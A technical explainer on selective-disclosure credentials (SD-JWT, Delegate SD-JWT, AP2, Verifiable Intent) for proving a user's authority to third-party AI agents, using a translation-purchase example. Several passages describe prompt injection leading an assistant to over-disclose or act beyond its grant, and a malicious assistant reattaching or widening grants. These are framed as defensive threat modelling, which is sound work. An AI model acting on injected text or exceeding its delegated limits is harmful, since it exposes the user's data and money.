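# Selective-disclosure credentials for proving a user's authority to third-party AI agents

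## What must a third-party agent know about the user, and what can it do without?

A selective-disclosure credential is a signed digital statement about a person that lets them show some of its contents and withhold the rest. For example, a bank might sign a statement containing a customer's name, account number and country of residence, and the customer could later show a shop only the country. These credentials have become relevant to AI agents, which are software that plans and carries out tasks for someone, because such agents now call agents run by other companies. Those companies may want proof that a human authorized the work.

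Several techniques can supply that proof without naming the human. An SD-JWT is a signed JSON token containing salted hashes of claims (short fingerprints with a random value mixed in), so its holder can choose which claims to reveal. A BBS signature covers a list of messages, and its holder can make fresh, unlinkable proofs from it that reveal only chosen messages. An anonymous credential lets someone prove that they have it, and what it contains, without making one use linkable to the next. Such credentials can be built with BBS signatures or general zero-knowledge proofs.

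Suppose Ana needs a 12-page contract translated, and she lets her assistant, an AI agent, spend up to €60 on the translation. The assistant finds a translation agent, run by another company, that quotes €48. The translation agent then calls a proofreading agent, run by a third company, to check the result. Ana has no account with either company and may never learn their names.

### Why the assistant's word is not evidence

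A message from the assistant that its user has approved the purchase would not prove it, because any program can send that message. The sender could be a bot with nobody behind it, or an assistant that picked up the order from hostile text on a web page. Under Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, Claude need not follow instructions from AI agents that are not its principals (the parties it acts for), and should treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information. These rules can keep a translation agent from obeying a stranger, but they don't give it a way to check whether the stranger's claim about Ana is true.

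Published descriptions of the calling agent have a similar weakness. In A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file with its name, skills and login requirements. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that operators write these cards themselves, and no third party vouches for what the agent is or how it behaves. A signature can show who published the card, but the card contains nothing about Ana.

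Even a properly signed record of authority can be false. OAuth, the framework behind many of the web's "allow access" screens, has an extension that lets a token record that one party acts for another. The Internet-Draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) notes that the extension treats these records as "informational only". It also describes a flaw that became known in February 2026. A compromised intermediary can submit a user's token from one delegation with an agent's token from another and get back a validly signed token for a chain of delegation that never occurred.

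The assistant could instead forward something that belongs to Ana, such as her login token or a scan of her ID card. Otsuka and colleagues argue that applying OAuth to agents unchanged pushes developers towards having the agent replay the user's token or use a fixed key that grants far too much access. A login token ties the call to a real account, but it can also reveal whose account it is. If it is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it, the translation company or a thief could reuse it. The ID scan names Ana, leaves copies with companies she did not choose, and does not show that she decided to buy a translation.

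*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, describes agents that act for a user "whose identity and intent are carried into the workflow". The translation agent needs evidence of the user's intent but can do without most of the user's identity information.

### Five facts the agent needs

Before the translation agent starts work on the contract, it has to establish that:

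- an issuer it accepts, here Ana's bank, vouches for a real account holder behind the order;
- a human approved this kind of task, since permission to buy train tickets does not cover translations;
- the price of €48 is within the limit that the human set;
- the grant is current, so it has not expired and Ana has not withdrawn it;
- the grant covers this recipient, and the assistant made this proof for it, so that no other company can pass off a copy as its own.

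That list does not include Ana's name, email address or account number. It also omits her full budget, both to protect her privacy and because a seller who learns that the buyer would pay €60 has little reason to quote €48. The translation agent also doesn't need the names of the other suppliers Ana permitted, which would reveal its competitors.

Grants for agents do contain details of this sort. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the *Checkout Mandate* sets out what an agent may buy and can restrict both the merchants and the items. *Delegate SD-JWT* (Oliver, 2026), a draft from Google, describes an agent that proves to one merchant that it may buy there without revealing which other merchants could have filled the order. Mastercard similarly says that selective disclosure in its Verifiable Intent system limits sharing to the minimum necessary, but this is the company's description of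 its own product, so it is better evidence of the design goal than of the result.

The information a third-party agent needs about the user depends on the goods being sold. W3C, the web's standards consortium, notes in its 2026 threat model for digital credentials that someone buying alcohol may have to prove they are over 18. Even then, the seller does not need their date of birth.

### Who signs, who presents and who checks

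*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), the SD-JWT standard (RFC 9901), distinguishes three roles. The issuer, which could be a bank, a government or an agent platform, signs a credential about the user. The holder, which may be the user's device or an agent, keeps the credential and presents it. The verifier checks what it receives. In Ana's case, this is the translation agent or the company that operates it. A presentation is what a holder sends to a verifier on one occasion to prove something from a credential.

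An assistant complicates this arrangement, because the bank's credential describes Ana and the assistant is not Ana. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, adds a fourth role, the delegate, and a separate signed document that gives the delegate its authority. Such a delegation is a grant by which a user lets an agent do a stated task within stated limits. Ana's would identify the assistant's key, the task, the €60 limit and an expiry date. Saavedra Martinez writes the verifier's job as a function:

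Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → {true, false}

Here C is the set of credentials, such as the bank's statement about Ana. The proof π shows that the sender controls the right keys. Δ is the ordered chain of grants, P is the verifier's policy (for instance, which banks it accepts), and S is the revocation status of the credentials and grants. The answer is true only if every part passes. A privacy-preserving scheme has to reach the same answer while showing the verifier as little of C and Δ as possible.

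The proofreading agent makes the chain longer. Each step should narrow the authority, so the translation agent may pass on permission to proofread this contract but not to order a second translation. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no production-ready standard in April 2026 let every service along such a chain trace the chain back to the human who started it.

### Hashes, signatures and zero-knowledge proofs

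A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, changing one letter gives a completely different output, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the output. Guessing still works when there are few possible inputs. SD-JWT adds the random salt because otherwise anyone could hash every whole number from 1 to 1,000 and see which result matches the hash of Ana's limit.

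The bank digitally signs Ana's credential with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the bank's key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the credential since.

Signatures also allow key binding, in which the presenter proves that they hold the private key tied to the credential. In SD-JWT, the holder signs the intended verifier's name, a hash of the token and a nonce, a one-time value that shows the signature is fresh. A company that copies the presentation cannot make a new one for another verifier. However, this protection depends on the next verifier enforcing key binding. Fett and colleagues warn that anyone who has an SD-JWT can forward it to a party that does not.

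A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a well-known illustration, a red ball and a green ball look identical to a colour-blind friend. The friend hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. Someone who can see the colours is always right, while someone who is guessing is right half the time and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ without learning which one is red.

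For Ana, the statement could be: "I have a grant signed with a key that an accepted bank vouches for, and its spending limit is at least €48." The last part is a predicate, a yes-or-no statement about a hidden value. With selective disclosure alone, the assistant would have to either show the €60 limit or omit it, unless somebody had signed a suitable yes-or-no claim in advance. That is easy to arrange for an age check, because everyone knows the threshold, but nobody knew the translation agent's price when Ana signed the grant.

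Two more terms apply when a service doesn't know who the user is. A nullifier is a value derived from a hidden secret that reveals repeated use without revealing the user. If the translation company offers one free page per person, a nullifier lets it refuse Ana a second free page without learning who she is. An anonymity set is the group of users who could equally have produced a given presentation. If a bank has two million customers with the same kind of credential, a proof that reveals only "customer of this bank" gives Ana an anonymity set of two million. If the proof also reveals her postcode, the set may shrink to a few hundred.

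### Hidden claims can still leave a trail

A credential can hide every fact about a user and still be used to track them, just as a form with every line blacked out can be recognized by its serial number. Fett and colleagues state that this is true of SD-JWT, where colluding issuers and verifiers can tell when they have seen the same credential, even if the holder disclosed none of the hidden claims.

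W3C rates credentials on two scales. The first is how much the user discloses, from showing a whole passport, to showing a single field, to proving only a fact such as adulthood. The second is how identifiable the user is, from a legal name, to a lasting pseudonym, to an anonymous but linkable address, to anonymity without links. Disclosing less data leaves less to match, but W3C warns that minimal disclosure no longer gives the expected protection once someone can link a person's separate assertions.

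Unlinkability means that two presentations, or an issuance and a presentation, cannot be tied to the same user. RFC 9901 divides it into four kinds by who is trying to make the link.

Presentation unlinkability limits what a single verifier can learn by comparing presentations. Ana's assistant orders the contract translation in March and a translation of a doctor's letter in May. If the presentations are unlinkable, the translation company cannot tell from them whether the same customer placed both orders.

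With verifier/verifier unlinkability, two companies that pool their records learn no more than each knew alone. Suppose Ana used the same credential to hire the translation agent anonymously and to buy a train ticket in her own name. Without this property, the two presentations could match, and a data breach at both companies would then reveal who the translation customer was. Unlinkability can't stop the translation and proofreading agents from linking their records of a single job, because the first calls the second and both handle the same contract, but it can help keep them from linking that job to her next one.

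Issuer/verifier unlinkability with an honest verifier is meant to keep the bank from learning that Ana bought a translation, assuming the translation company does not share its records. RFC 9901 says this is generally achievable, with a caveat about revocation. If the translation agent asks the bank whether Ana's credential is still valid, the request can reveal the purchase, and its timing can be a clue.

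The most demanding kind of unlinkability does not assume that the verifier is honest. The bank should be unable to recognize Ana's presentation even if the translation company hands over everything it received, whether through carelessness, by agreement, after a break-in or under compulsion. Fett and colleagues warn that a government that issues credentials might have the power to make verifiers report back, and that a large platform might reward those that do. They acknowledge that SD-JWT cannot provide this kind of unlinkability, because the verifier receives the issuer's signature itself and can send it back.

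All four kinds hold only if the disclosed claims do not themselves identify the user. A taxpayer number would defeat any of them, and the contract might too if it contains Ana's name.

### What a valid proof leaves open

When every check succeeds, the translation agent knows that someone in control of a key that the bank has tied to a real account approved certain limits. A signature can't establish that this person was Ana, since someone else may have had access to the key, or that she understood what she approved. In AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the shopping agent creates the content of the authorization, and a component called the trusted surface displays it to the user. The user therefore approves terms that software drafted, and she may do so on a small screen without reading them.

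The proof establishes the limits on the assistant's authority, not whether the assistant uses good judgement within them. Otsuka and colleagues stress that an agent with flawless credentials can depart from its mandate right after authenticating, because of injected instructions or an error. The translation agent can reject a €75 order as over the limit, but every check still passes if the assistant sends the wrong contract and pays €48 to have it translated.

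## How does an SD-JWT hide claims, and why can its holder still be traced?

An SD-JWT hides claims by keeping them outside the document that the issuer signs. The signed document contains only a hash of each claim, and the holder chooses which claims to send with it. RFC 9901, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in November 2025, defines the format. It needs only hashing and ordinary signatures, but the holder sends the same signed document every time, so anyone who sees it twice can recognize it.

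### From claim to hash

Suppose Ana's bank issues a credential with five claims: her name, her date of birth, her account number, her country, and a statement that the bank has checked her identity. Her phone holds the credential, and the assistant needs a further signed grant to act under it. The translation company wants to know that a bank has checked the customer's identity, and it needs her country to calculate sales tax.

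For each claim, the bank picks a random salt and writes a short list containing the salt, the claim's name and its value. It encodes this list as a string of plain characters, called a disclosure. The bank then hashes the disclosure, normally with SHA-256, and puts the hash into the token. Software can write the same JSON data with different spacing or different codes for an accented letter, and each variant would have a different hash. Fett and colleagues avoid this problem by hashing the encoded string rather than the JSON itself, which preserves the bank's exact spacing and character codes.

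Ana's five claims might look like this, with invented salts and hashes cut short:

| Claim | Value | Salt | Hash in the signed token | Disclosed to the translation agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name | Ana Sousa | q7Lx… | Vd3k… | no |
| birthdate | 1988-04-17 | T0mz… | a9Qe… | no |
| account_number | 44710932 | e5Hw… | m2Xr… | no |
| country | PT | Zk8c… | 7GtB… | yes |
| identity_checked | true | 3nYp… | Lw5s… | yes |

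The bank shuffles the hashes so that their order reveals nothing. It adds its own identifier, an expiry date and the public key of Ana's phone in readable form, then signs the whole token. Issuers must not let holders hide anything that determines whether the credential is valid, since Ana could otherwise withhold an expiry date that had passed. The hashes hide the names of claims as well as their values, so the translation company cannot see that one hash stands for a date of birth.

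Ana's phone receives the signed token and all five disclosures. To order the translation, it sends the token and two of them, joined by tildes, with a key-binding token at the end:

`signed token ~ country ~ identity_checked ~ key-binding token`

The translation agent checks the bank's signature, hashes the two disclosures and looks for the results among the hashes in the token. It ignores the three hashes for which it has no disclosure, but it must reject the presentation if a disclosure matches no hash in the token or if the same hash appears twice. This comparison stops Ana from changing her country to Switzerland, because the altered disclosure would have a hash that the bank never signed. A verifier that skipped the comparison and read the values straight from the disclosures would accept the forgery.

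The bank decides which parts of her data Ana can show separately. If it hashes her address as a single claim, she has to show all of it or none. If it hashes the street, town and country separately, she can show the country alone. The bank can also nest these hashes inside another disclosure, so that a verifier who does not receive that disclosure cannot tell that the credential contains an address.

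### Salts and decoys

The salts have to be long enough to prevent guessing, because a century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth and "identity_checked" is either true or false. Fett and colleagues recommend salts with at least 128 random bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts. A computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need around 10¹⁹ years to test them all with a single date.

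Even long salts fail if the bank reuses them, because every disclosure contains its salt in readable form. If Ana's country and date of birth had the same salt, showing her country would let the translation company test those 36,500 dates in less than a second. The bank therefore has to generate each salt independently.

The number of hashes can also reveal information. Suppose the bank adds a sixth claim, the name of a debt adviser, only for customers in financial difficulty. The translation company couldn't read the claim, but it would see six hashes where most customers have five. To prevent this, the bank can add decoy digests, which are hashes of random numbers that don't correspond to any claim. If the bank adds one decoy to each token with five claims, every token contains six hashes and the count no longer identifies the customers in difficulty. RFC 9901 recommends decoys where the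 presence of a claim would be informative. With SHA-256, each decoy adds a 43-character string to the token's contents.

### The key-binding token

The bank's signature covers all five hashes, but it does not cover Ana's choice of which disclosures to send. Someone who intercepted the presentation could remove her country and the rest would still pass the signature check. Ana's phone prevents this with the key-binding token, a small signed message with four required fields:

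- the identifier of the recipient, here the translation agent;
- the nonce for this transaction;
- the time at which the phone created it;
- a hash of the bank's signed token together with the two chosen disclosures.

If an intermediary removes the country, the hash no longer matches. The other fields let the recipient detect a copy sent to a different company or sent again the next day.

The verifier must still require key binding, because an SD-JWT without a key-binding token is also a valid format, and a thief could remove the token from the end and present the rest. Fett and colleagues therefore require verifiers to decide in advance whether a transaction needs key binding, and forbid them to base that decision on what the holder sends.

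### What stays the same

The translation company never receives Ana's name, but it receives several values that no other customer has: the bank's signature, the list of hashes (including those for the three claims she withheld), and her phone's public key. The issue and expiry times can further narrow down which customer she is if the bank records them to the second. Her phone cannot disguise the hashes, the key or the times, because changing any of them would invalidate the bank's signature.

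If the two companies compare their files, they can use the signature alone to match the translation order with the train ticket that Ana bought in her own name. They can do this even when she discloses no claims, because an SD-JWT with no disclosures still includes the whole signed token. The key-binding token is different each time, but that doesn't prevent the match, because a verifier needs the same public key to check it each time.

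If the bank kept the signature or public key from Ana's credential, it can make the same match with any presentation that a verifier shares. RFC 9901 advises issuers not to store signed tokens after issuing them, and verifiers not to store them after checking them. It allows exceptions for strong reasons such as legal audits, and a bank may well have such a reason. Ana cannot check what either the bank or the verifier has kept.

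### 280 credentials a week

The usual remedy is batch issuance. The bank gives Ana many credentials with the same five claims, and her phone uses each one once. Denis, a mailing-list contributor, pointed out in comments on an early draft of the standard that this fails if the credentials all contain the same public key. He added that each credential also needs different salts, because identical claims with identical salts produce identical hashes. The published standard requires new keys and salts for every credential in the batch, so each one has its own hashes and signature.

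Verifiers could also link credentials from the same batch by their timestamps. If the bank stamps a whole batch with 14:03:27 on 7 October, few other customers will share that second. The bank can round the time down to the start of the day, or give each credential a random issue time within the past 24 hours and adjust its expiry accordingly. With rounding, Ana's anonymity set is at most the customers whose credentials the bank issued on the same day. For a bank with two million customers whose weekly renewals are spread evenly, that is about 286,000 people.

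Agents can use up credentials much faster than people. Someone who shows a digital ID a few times a week needs only a small batch, but an assistant may contact dozens of services to compare prices. If Ana's assistant deals with 40 recipients a day and her phone renews its supply weekly, she needs 40 × 7 = 280 single-use credentials. Each has its own key, so the phone must also create and protect 280 key pairs.

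The example credential in RFC 9901 is about two kilobytes with all its disclosures, so storing 280 of that size would take only a little over half a megabyte. Signing them is more work for the bank. If all two million customers were as busy as Ana, it would have to produce 560 million signatures a week, or about 926 every second, compared with about three a second if each customer got one credential per week.

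A batch can also run out. If the assistant contacts 300 recipients in a week, the phone has to reuse 20 credentials or request more, and the bank learns from an extra request that Ana has been unusually busy. A larger fixed batch makes this less likely but leaves more credentials unused in quiet weeks. The phone could also assign one credential to each company and reuse it there. The table shows what each policy protects, provided that the disclosed claims do not identify Ana and that status checks send no information to the bank.

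| Kind of unlinkability | One credential for everything | One per verifier | One per presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between presentations to one verifier | no | no | yes |
| Between two verifiers | no | yes | yes |
| Between issuer and an honest verifier | yes | yes | yes |
| Between issuer and a verifier that shares its data | no | no | no |

The last row stays the same for any batch size. The bank signed all 280 credentials for Ana, and it can store 280 signatures next to her name almost as easily as one.

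### The dispute over the warning

The IETF's OAuth working group, which developed the standard, argued at length about how plainly to warn people of this. In July 2024 Watson Ladd complained, in a message quoted in Wayne Chang's reply, that the draft did not make the problem prominent enough. Ladd wrote that users would make bad decisions because they would not expect an SD-JWT, unlike a driving licence, to leave a trace of where they had shown it. He wanted the group to consider a government that issues credentials for age checks and then imprisons or executes people for the websites they visit. He thought the standard should at least make batch issuance and single use compulsory.

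John Bradley, another participant, agreed that holders needed batches of credentials and single-use keys, and that only different cryptography would solve collusion with the issuer. But he noted that the format for mobile driving licences had the same weakness. He saw few options beyond documenting the risk, short of halting those licences and the EU's digital identity programme.

That December, Ladd (2024) proposed in *SD-JWT linkability* a ban on using SD-JWT where the disclosed information does not identify the user. Unlike people who show their name, people who show only that they are over 18 are likely to think they are anonymous. Daniel Fett, who co-wrote the standard, suggested allowing such uses if applications informed users about possible tracking. Ladd replied, "Telling users does not work", and compared such notices to the certificate warnings in web browsers. Opponents of a ban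 argued that SD-JWT was sometimes the best deployable technology for proving age and still revealed less than the alternatives.

Ladd then dropped the mandates and offered a descriptive paragraph. In January, Campbell (2025), in *Reminder*, announced that a version of the paragraph would go into the draft unless anyone objected. Paul Bastian thought one sentence saying SD-JWT is not an anonymous credential system would be enough, as the draft already covered most of the rest. He also saw a "slippery slope" in making standards list everything they were not. Dean Saxe agreed with him. Ladd (2025), in *Reminder*, insisted that the group should acknowledge "explicitly and prominently" that SD-JWT did not meet a security definition the field had accepted for two decades. He said anything less risked people thinking SD-JWT did more than it does.

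The draft included the paragraph. In *-15 of SD-JWT*, Ladd (2025) welcomed the rough consensus but asked for the paragraph to be moved to the top of the privacy discussion. He also objected to the draft's claim that batch issuance achieves presentation unlinkability. The draft defined that property for two presentations of the same credential, so in his view using different credentials only "works around the lack of" it. He later agreed that editorial changes need not delay the draft.

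In the published standard, the paragraph comes at the end of the discussion of unlinkability, which still includes the statement that batch issuance can achieve unlinkability. The standard does not prohibit any of the uses that worried Ladd or require batches. The group therefore accepted his description of the problem but none of the rules he had proposed. Bastian had a point that a careful reader could already find the facts, but Ladd's doubts about warnings matter more when an agent is involved. Ana's assistant might make 40 presentations in a day, and she is unlikely to read a notice about each one, if she sees it at all.

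### Hardware that forgets

Chang's reply to Ladd proposed a technical fix that would keep existing credential formats. *Provably Forgotten Signatures*, from SpruceID, the digital identity company where Chang works, describes how an issuer could sign a credential without ever seeing the finished signature. The signing would take place in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read.

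In Ana's case, the bank would send her five claims into this environment, and her phone would send its public key, encrypted so that only the environment could read it. The environment would assemble the credential and sign it using a security module that nothing else at the bank could access. It would then encrypt the credential for Ana's phone, along with an attestation, a signed statement that the process had followed the rules. The bank would know it had issued Ana a credential but would have no signature or key to compare with a verifier's records. Combined with single-use credentials, this process is meant to prevent both verifiers and the issuer from tracking Ana.

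The main attraction is that only the issuer has to change its systems. Wallets and verifiers could keep using SD-JWT, and the signatures could still come from hardware that meets government security standards, which newer privacy-preserving schemes often cannot use.

The proposal moves Ana's trust from the bank to the company that made the hardware. SpruceID acknowledges that attackers have broken into such environments before, and recommends several layers of protection around them. Guidelines for US mobile driving licences also recommend that issuers keep some of the values this design would erase. Without a record of its signatures, an issuer would find it harder to notice that someone had stolen its signing key. Revocation poses a similar problem, because any status number that the bank can trace to Ana would restore the link. SpruceID listed a formal security analysis and prototypes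 with real credential formats as work still to be done, so its design has not yet been shown to close the gap in SD-JWT.

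## How does a user pass SD-JWT authority to an agent?

Ana's assistant cannot present her bank credential by itself, because the private key that signs the key-binding token is on her phone. Her phone can instead sign a grant that names the assistant's own key and limits what the assistant may do with it. This is safer than copying her key to the assistant, which would let it sign anything in her name. Delegate SD-JWT, Oliver's April 2026 draft, defines a format for such grants. Google's AP2 uses this format for purchases, and Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, has a similar structure.

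### A key-binding token with a grant inside

In an ordinary SD-JWT presentation, nothing can follow the key-binding token. Oliver turns this token into an SD-JWT of its own, with its own salted hashes and disclosures. Ana's phone still signs the token with the key named in the bank's credential, which proves that the rightful holder made it. The token now also contains the terms of a grant, including the assistant's public key. The assistant can then add a final key-binding token, signed with its own private key.

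For the contract translation, the chain has three signed parts:

| Part | Signer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Bank credential | Ana's bank | five hashed claims, an expiry date, the phone's public key |
| Grant | Ana's phone | a hash of the bank credential, the task, a price limit, the permitted sellers, an expiry time, the assistant's public key |
| Order token | the assistant | the recipient, a nonce, the time, a hash of the grant |

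The assistant stores the bank credential, the grant and its own private key. It also has the disclosures for Ana's country and the bank's identity check, while her phone keeps the ones for her name, date of birth and account number. Hostile text on a web page might trick the assistant into disclosing everything it has, but that would not include the bank's signed record of her name.

For each recipient, the assistant creates a new order token and sends the whole chain as one string:

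`bank credential ~ country ~ identity_checked ~~ grant ~ terms ~ order token`

Oliver makes the assistant's key optional in the last grant of a chain. If Ana's phone leaves the key out, anyone who obtains the grant can use it, so a grant to spend money should include the key.

When the phone signs a grant, it acts as an issuer, and Oliver notes that it then has an issuer's security duties. For example, it must salt each permitted seller on Ana's list separately so that the translation company can't test guesses about its competitors.

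### How the translation agent checks the chain

The translation agent needs to know only the bank's public key in advance, since each part of the chain supplies the key for the next. It proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the string at the tildes. The double tilde marks the end of the bank's part and the start of Ana's grant.
2. It checks the bank's signature and matches the two disclosures to their hashes. The bank credential gives it the phone's public key.
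3. It checks the signature on the grant with the phone's key, and makes sure that the assistant has disclosed exactly one set of terms.
4. It hashes the bank credential and compares the result with the hash in the grant.
5. It takes the assistant's public key from the terms and uses it to check the order token, including the recipient, the nonce and the hash of the grant.

If any step fails, it must reject the whole chain.

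The hash comparison in step 4 prevents a grant from being attached to a different credential. Suppose Ana's employer has given her a credential for ordering at its expense, and her phone uses the same key for this credential as for the bank's. Without the comparison, a malicious assistant could take the grant she signed for her own translation and attach it to the employer's credential. Both signatures would be valid, because the phone's key is the right one for both credentials, and the employer might be billed. Oliver therefore requires the verifier to check that the credential identifies the key that signed the grant and that the grant contains the hash of the credential.

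These steps establish only who signed what. Oliver leaves the application that receives the terms to decide whether they allow a €48 translation.

### sd_hash and issuer_jwt_hash

Ana's phone can calculate the hash in step 4 in two ways. The `sd_hash` field covers the bank's signed token and the disclosures the phone passed on, so the assistant has to send the translation agent both the country and the identity check. Leaving one out would change the hash. The `issuer_jwt_hash` field covers only the bank's signed token, so the assistant can omit Ana's country when a seller doesn't need it for tax.

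That freedom also creates a risk, because `issuer_jwt_hash` doesn't cover disclosures and so cannot stop the assistant from adding one. Suppose Ana uses the same bank credential to buy a train ticket in her own name and gives the assistant the disclosure for her name. A careless or compromised assistant could then attach her name to the translation order, and the chain would still pass. With `sd_hash`, the extra disclosure would make the check fail. Ana is therefore safer with `issuer_jwt_hash` if the assistant only ever receives harmless disclosures, but safer with `sd_hash` if it also has her name.

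### Five price limits under one signature

Oliver lets an agent withhold any part of its grant that the user has made selectively disclosable. A price limit must therefore stay readable in the terms, or the assistant could hide the €60 limit and spend €100. But the translation company can then see how much Ana would pay.

A feature that Oliver added for convenience partly solves this problem. Some phones require a fingerprint for every signature, so he lets one signature cover a list of grants. The phone replaces each grant with a hash, and the assistant must disclose exactly one grant to each verifier. Ana could sign five grants that differ only in their limits: €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60. When the translation company quotes €48, the assistant discloses the €50 grant. The company learns that Ana will pay at least €50, but not that she would pay €60. The five hashes may suggest that other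 limits exist, although the phone can add decoys to obscure the number.

The rule about disclosing one grant applies to each presentation, so the assistant can still use another grant elsewhere. If it used all five with different sellers, it could spend 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 + 60 = €200, and no seller would see anything wrong. Even a single grant can be overspent, because two sellers can each accept it without knowing about the other. Someone who sees all the payments, such as Ana's bank, has to track the total spent.

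### Passing authority on to the proofreading agent

The assistant signs a second grant, which names the translation agent's key and allows that agent to have this contract proofread for up to €10. The translation agent then signs an order token for the proofreading agent, which has to check four signatures instead of three. The table assumes that both grants use `issuer_jwt_hash`.

| Information | Assistant | Translation agent | Proofreading agent |
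|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's signature and list of hashes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ana's name, date of birth and account number in the bank credential | no | no | no |
| Ana's country | yes | yes | can be withheld |
| Phone's public key | yes | yes | yes |
| Price limits in Ana's grant | all five | €50 | €50 |
| Assistant's public key | yes | yes | yes |
| Terms of the proofreading grant | yes | yes | yes |

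The proofreading agent therefore receives more than it needs. It has to check Ana's grant to the assistant, so it learns that her translation budget was at least €50. That gives it a good idea of what its own client is charging. Oliver intends verifiers to see the full chain, and hiding the intermediate links requires different cryptography.

Oliver's checks also don't require the second grant to be narrower than Ana's. If the assistant wrote €500 instead of €10, every signature and hash would still match. So the proofreading agent has to understand both grants and compare them itself. Ana can state in the readable part of her grant whether the assistant may pass its authority on, and for which tasks, but he doesn't define a standard wording for this. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* accepts that one shopping agent could in principle delegate to another, but leaves this out of scope.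 Ana's proofreading order therefore has a proposed format, but there are no agreed rules for interpreting it.

The format is still at an early stage. In July 2026 it was Oliver's individual submission, which no IETF working group had adopted, and the April version expires on 23 October unless he renews or replaces it. The draft also spells one of its type labels two ways, `kb+sd-jwt+kb` in the definitions and `kb-sd-jwt+kb` in the checking procedure. Developers who followed different passages would build programs that reject each other's grants.

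### AP2's separate mandates for the seller and the bank

AP2 calls its grants mandates. An open mandate contains the limits that the user approved, and a closed mandate commits the agent to one order. Each comes in two types. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card. It goes to the provider of the payment credential (in Ana's case, her bank), the card network and the seller's payment processor.

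Ana's order would run like this:

1. The assistant drafts two open mandates. One allows a contract translation from any of three companies, and the other allows a payment of up to €60.
2. Her phone displays them and signs them once she approves. She can then put the phone away.
3. The translation agent sends the assistant a signed order for €48.
4. The assistant signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, each with the hash of that order.
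5. The bank checks the open and closed payment mandates and returns a payment token.
6. The translation agent receives the token and the checkout mandates, checks the mandates and starts work.

In step 2, one signature can cover both mandates when they are in the same list that held Ana's five price limits. In an example from AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the list consists of a checkout mandate and a payment mandate, and each recipient needs to see only its own mandate.

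AP2 also specifies the comparison that Oliver leaves to the application. The verifier must check the closed mandate against every limit in every open mandate and treat any limit it doesn't recognize as a failure. If Ana allows only certified translators but the translation company's software has no such category, the software must refuse the order or ask Ana to approve it directly.

With separate mandates, the €60 limit goes to the bank and doesn't have to go to the seller. This protection may fail if the seller processes its own payments, which AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows. In the documentation's purchase flow, the payment processor checks the payment mandates inside the token, so the translation company could read the limit if it acted as its own processor.

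The bank learns who received the money and how much, because AP2 requires both in the closed payment mandate. It gets only a hash of the order, so it doesn't learn that the €48 paid for a translated employment contract. AP2 requires this hash to include enough randomness to prevent guessing.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires open mandates to use selective disclosure for limits that don't apply to the current order, so the translation company sees its own name on the list of permitted sellers but not the other two. The phone may add decoys to hide how many sellers Ana approved. To prevent double spending, the agent must not sign overlapping orders under one open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the earlier one, and the bank may refuse overlapping payments. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

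AP2 treats every AI agent as a potential attacker, because its designers consider it infeasible to prevent hostile instructions from reaching one. Yet it relies on the agent to protect the user's privacy by choosing which disclosures to send. Sellers can enforce spending limits, but nobody downstream can enforce a limit on disclosure, because they would already have received the extra data. Using ordinary software instead of the language model to make the choice reduces the risk, but it is more reliable for Ana's phone to withhold the disclosures that the assistant doesn't need.

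### Verifiable Intent's three layers

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) uses the same kind of chain and fixes an approximate lifetime for each layer:

| Layer | Signer | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | credential provider | email address, last four card digits, card scheme, public key of the user's device | about a year |
| 2, immediate mode | user's device | the final order and payment | about 15 minutes |
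| 2, autonomous mode | user's device | limits on the order and payment, the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, autonomous mode only | agent | the final order for the merchant, the final payment for the card network | about 5 minutes |

In immediate mode, Ana would see the €48 order and approve it herself. The assistant only forwards what she signed, so layer 2 doesn't name the assistant's key and there is no layer 3. In autonomous mode, she sets the limits, and the assistant chooses the seller and signs the final order up to 30 days later.

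The assistant signs layer 3 as two separate tokens. The merchant's token contains the order, and the card network's contains the amount and the payment method. Both also contain the same hash of the order, so that in a dispute the two companies can show that their tokens refer to the same purchase.

Mastercard distinguishes limits that software can enforce, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptions that only provide context, such as a product's brand or colour. For a translation, the target language might well count as a description. A €48 order with a permitted company could then pass the enforceable checks even if the assistant had asked for Dutch instead of German.

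Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, wrote in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that the system "links identity, intent, and action into a single, privacy-preserving record". According to an article on the website of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, no single participant sees the full record. These descriptions are compatible, but the second depends on the participants not sharing their parts. If the merchant and the card network compare files, they can use the shared hash to match the two halves of every purchase. They can also use the agent's key, because Mastercard requires the same key in both mandates. AP2 has the same property, and it leaves any such exchange of data to agreements outside the protocol.

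Both systems are still under development. Verifiable Intent was a version 0.1 draft with sample code in April 2026. Fourez had announced in March that Mastercard would build it into Agent Pay, its payment service for AI agents, in the following months. AP2 was at version 0.2 in August, and work on it continues in the FIDO Alliance. AP2's mandates rely on IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2026), a credential format that was also still a draft in August.

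### One device key for a year of purchases

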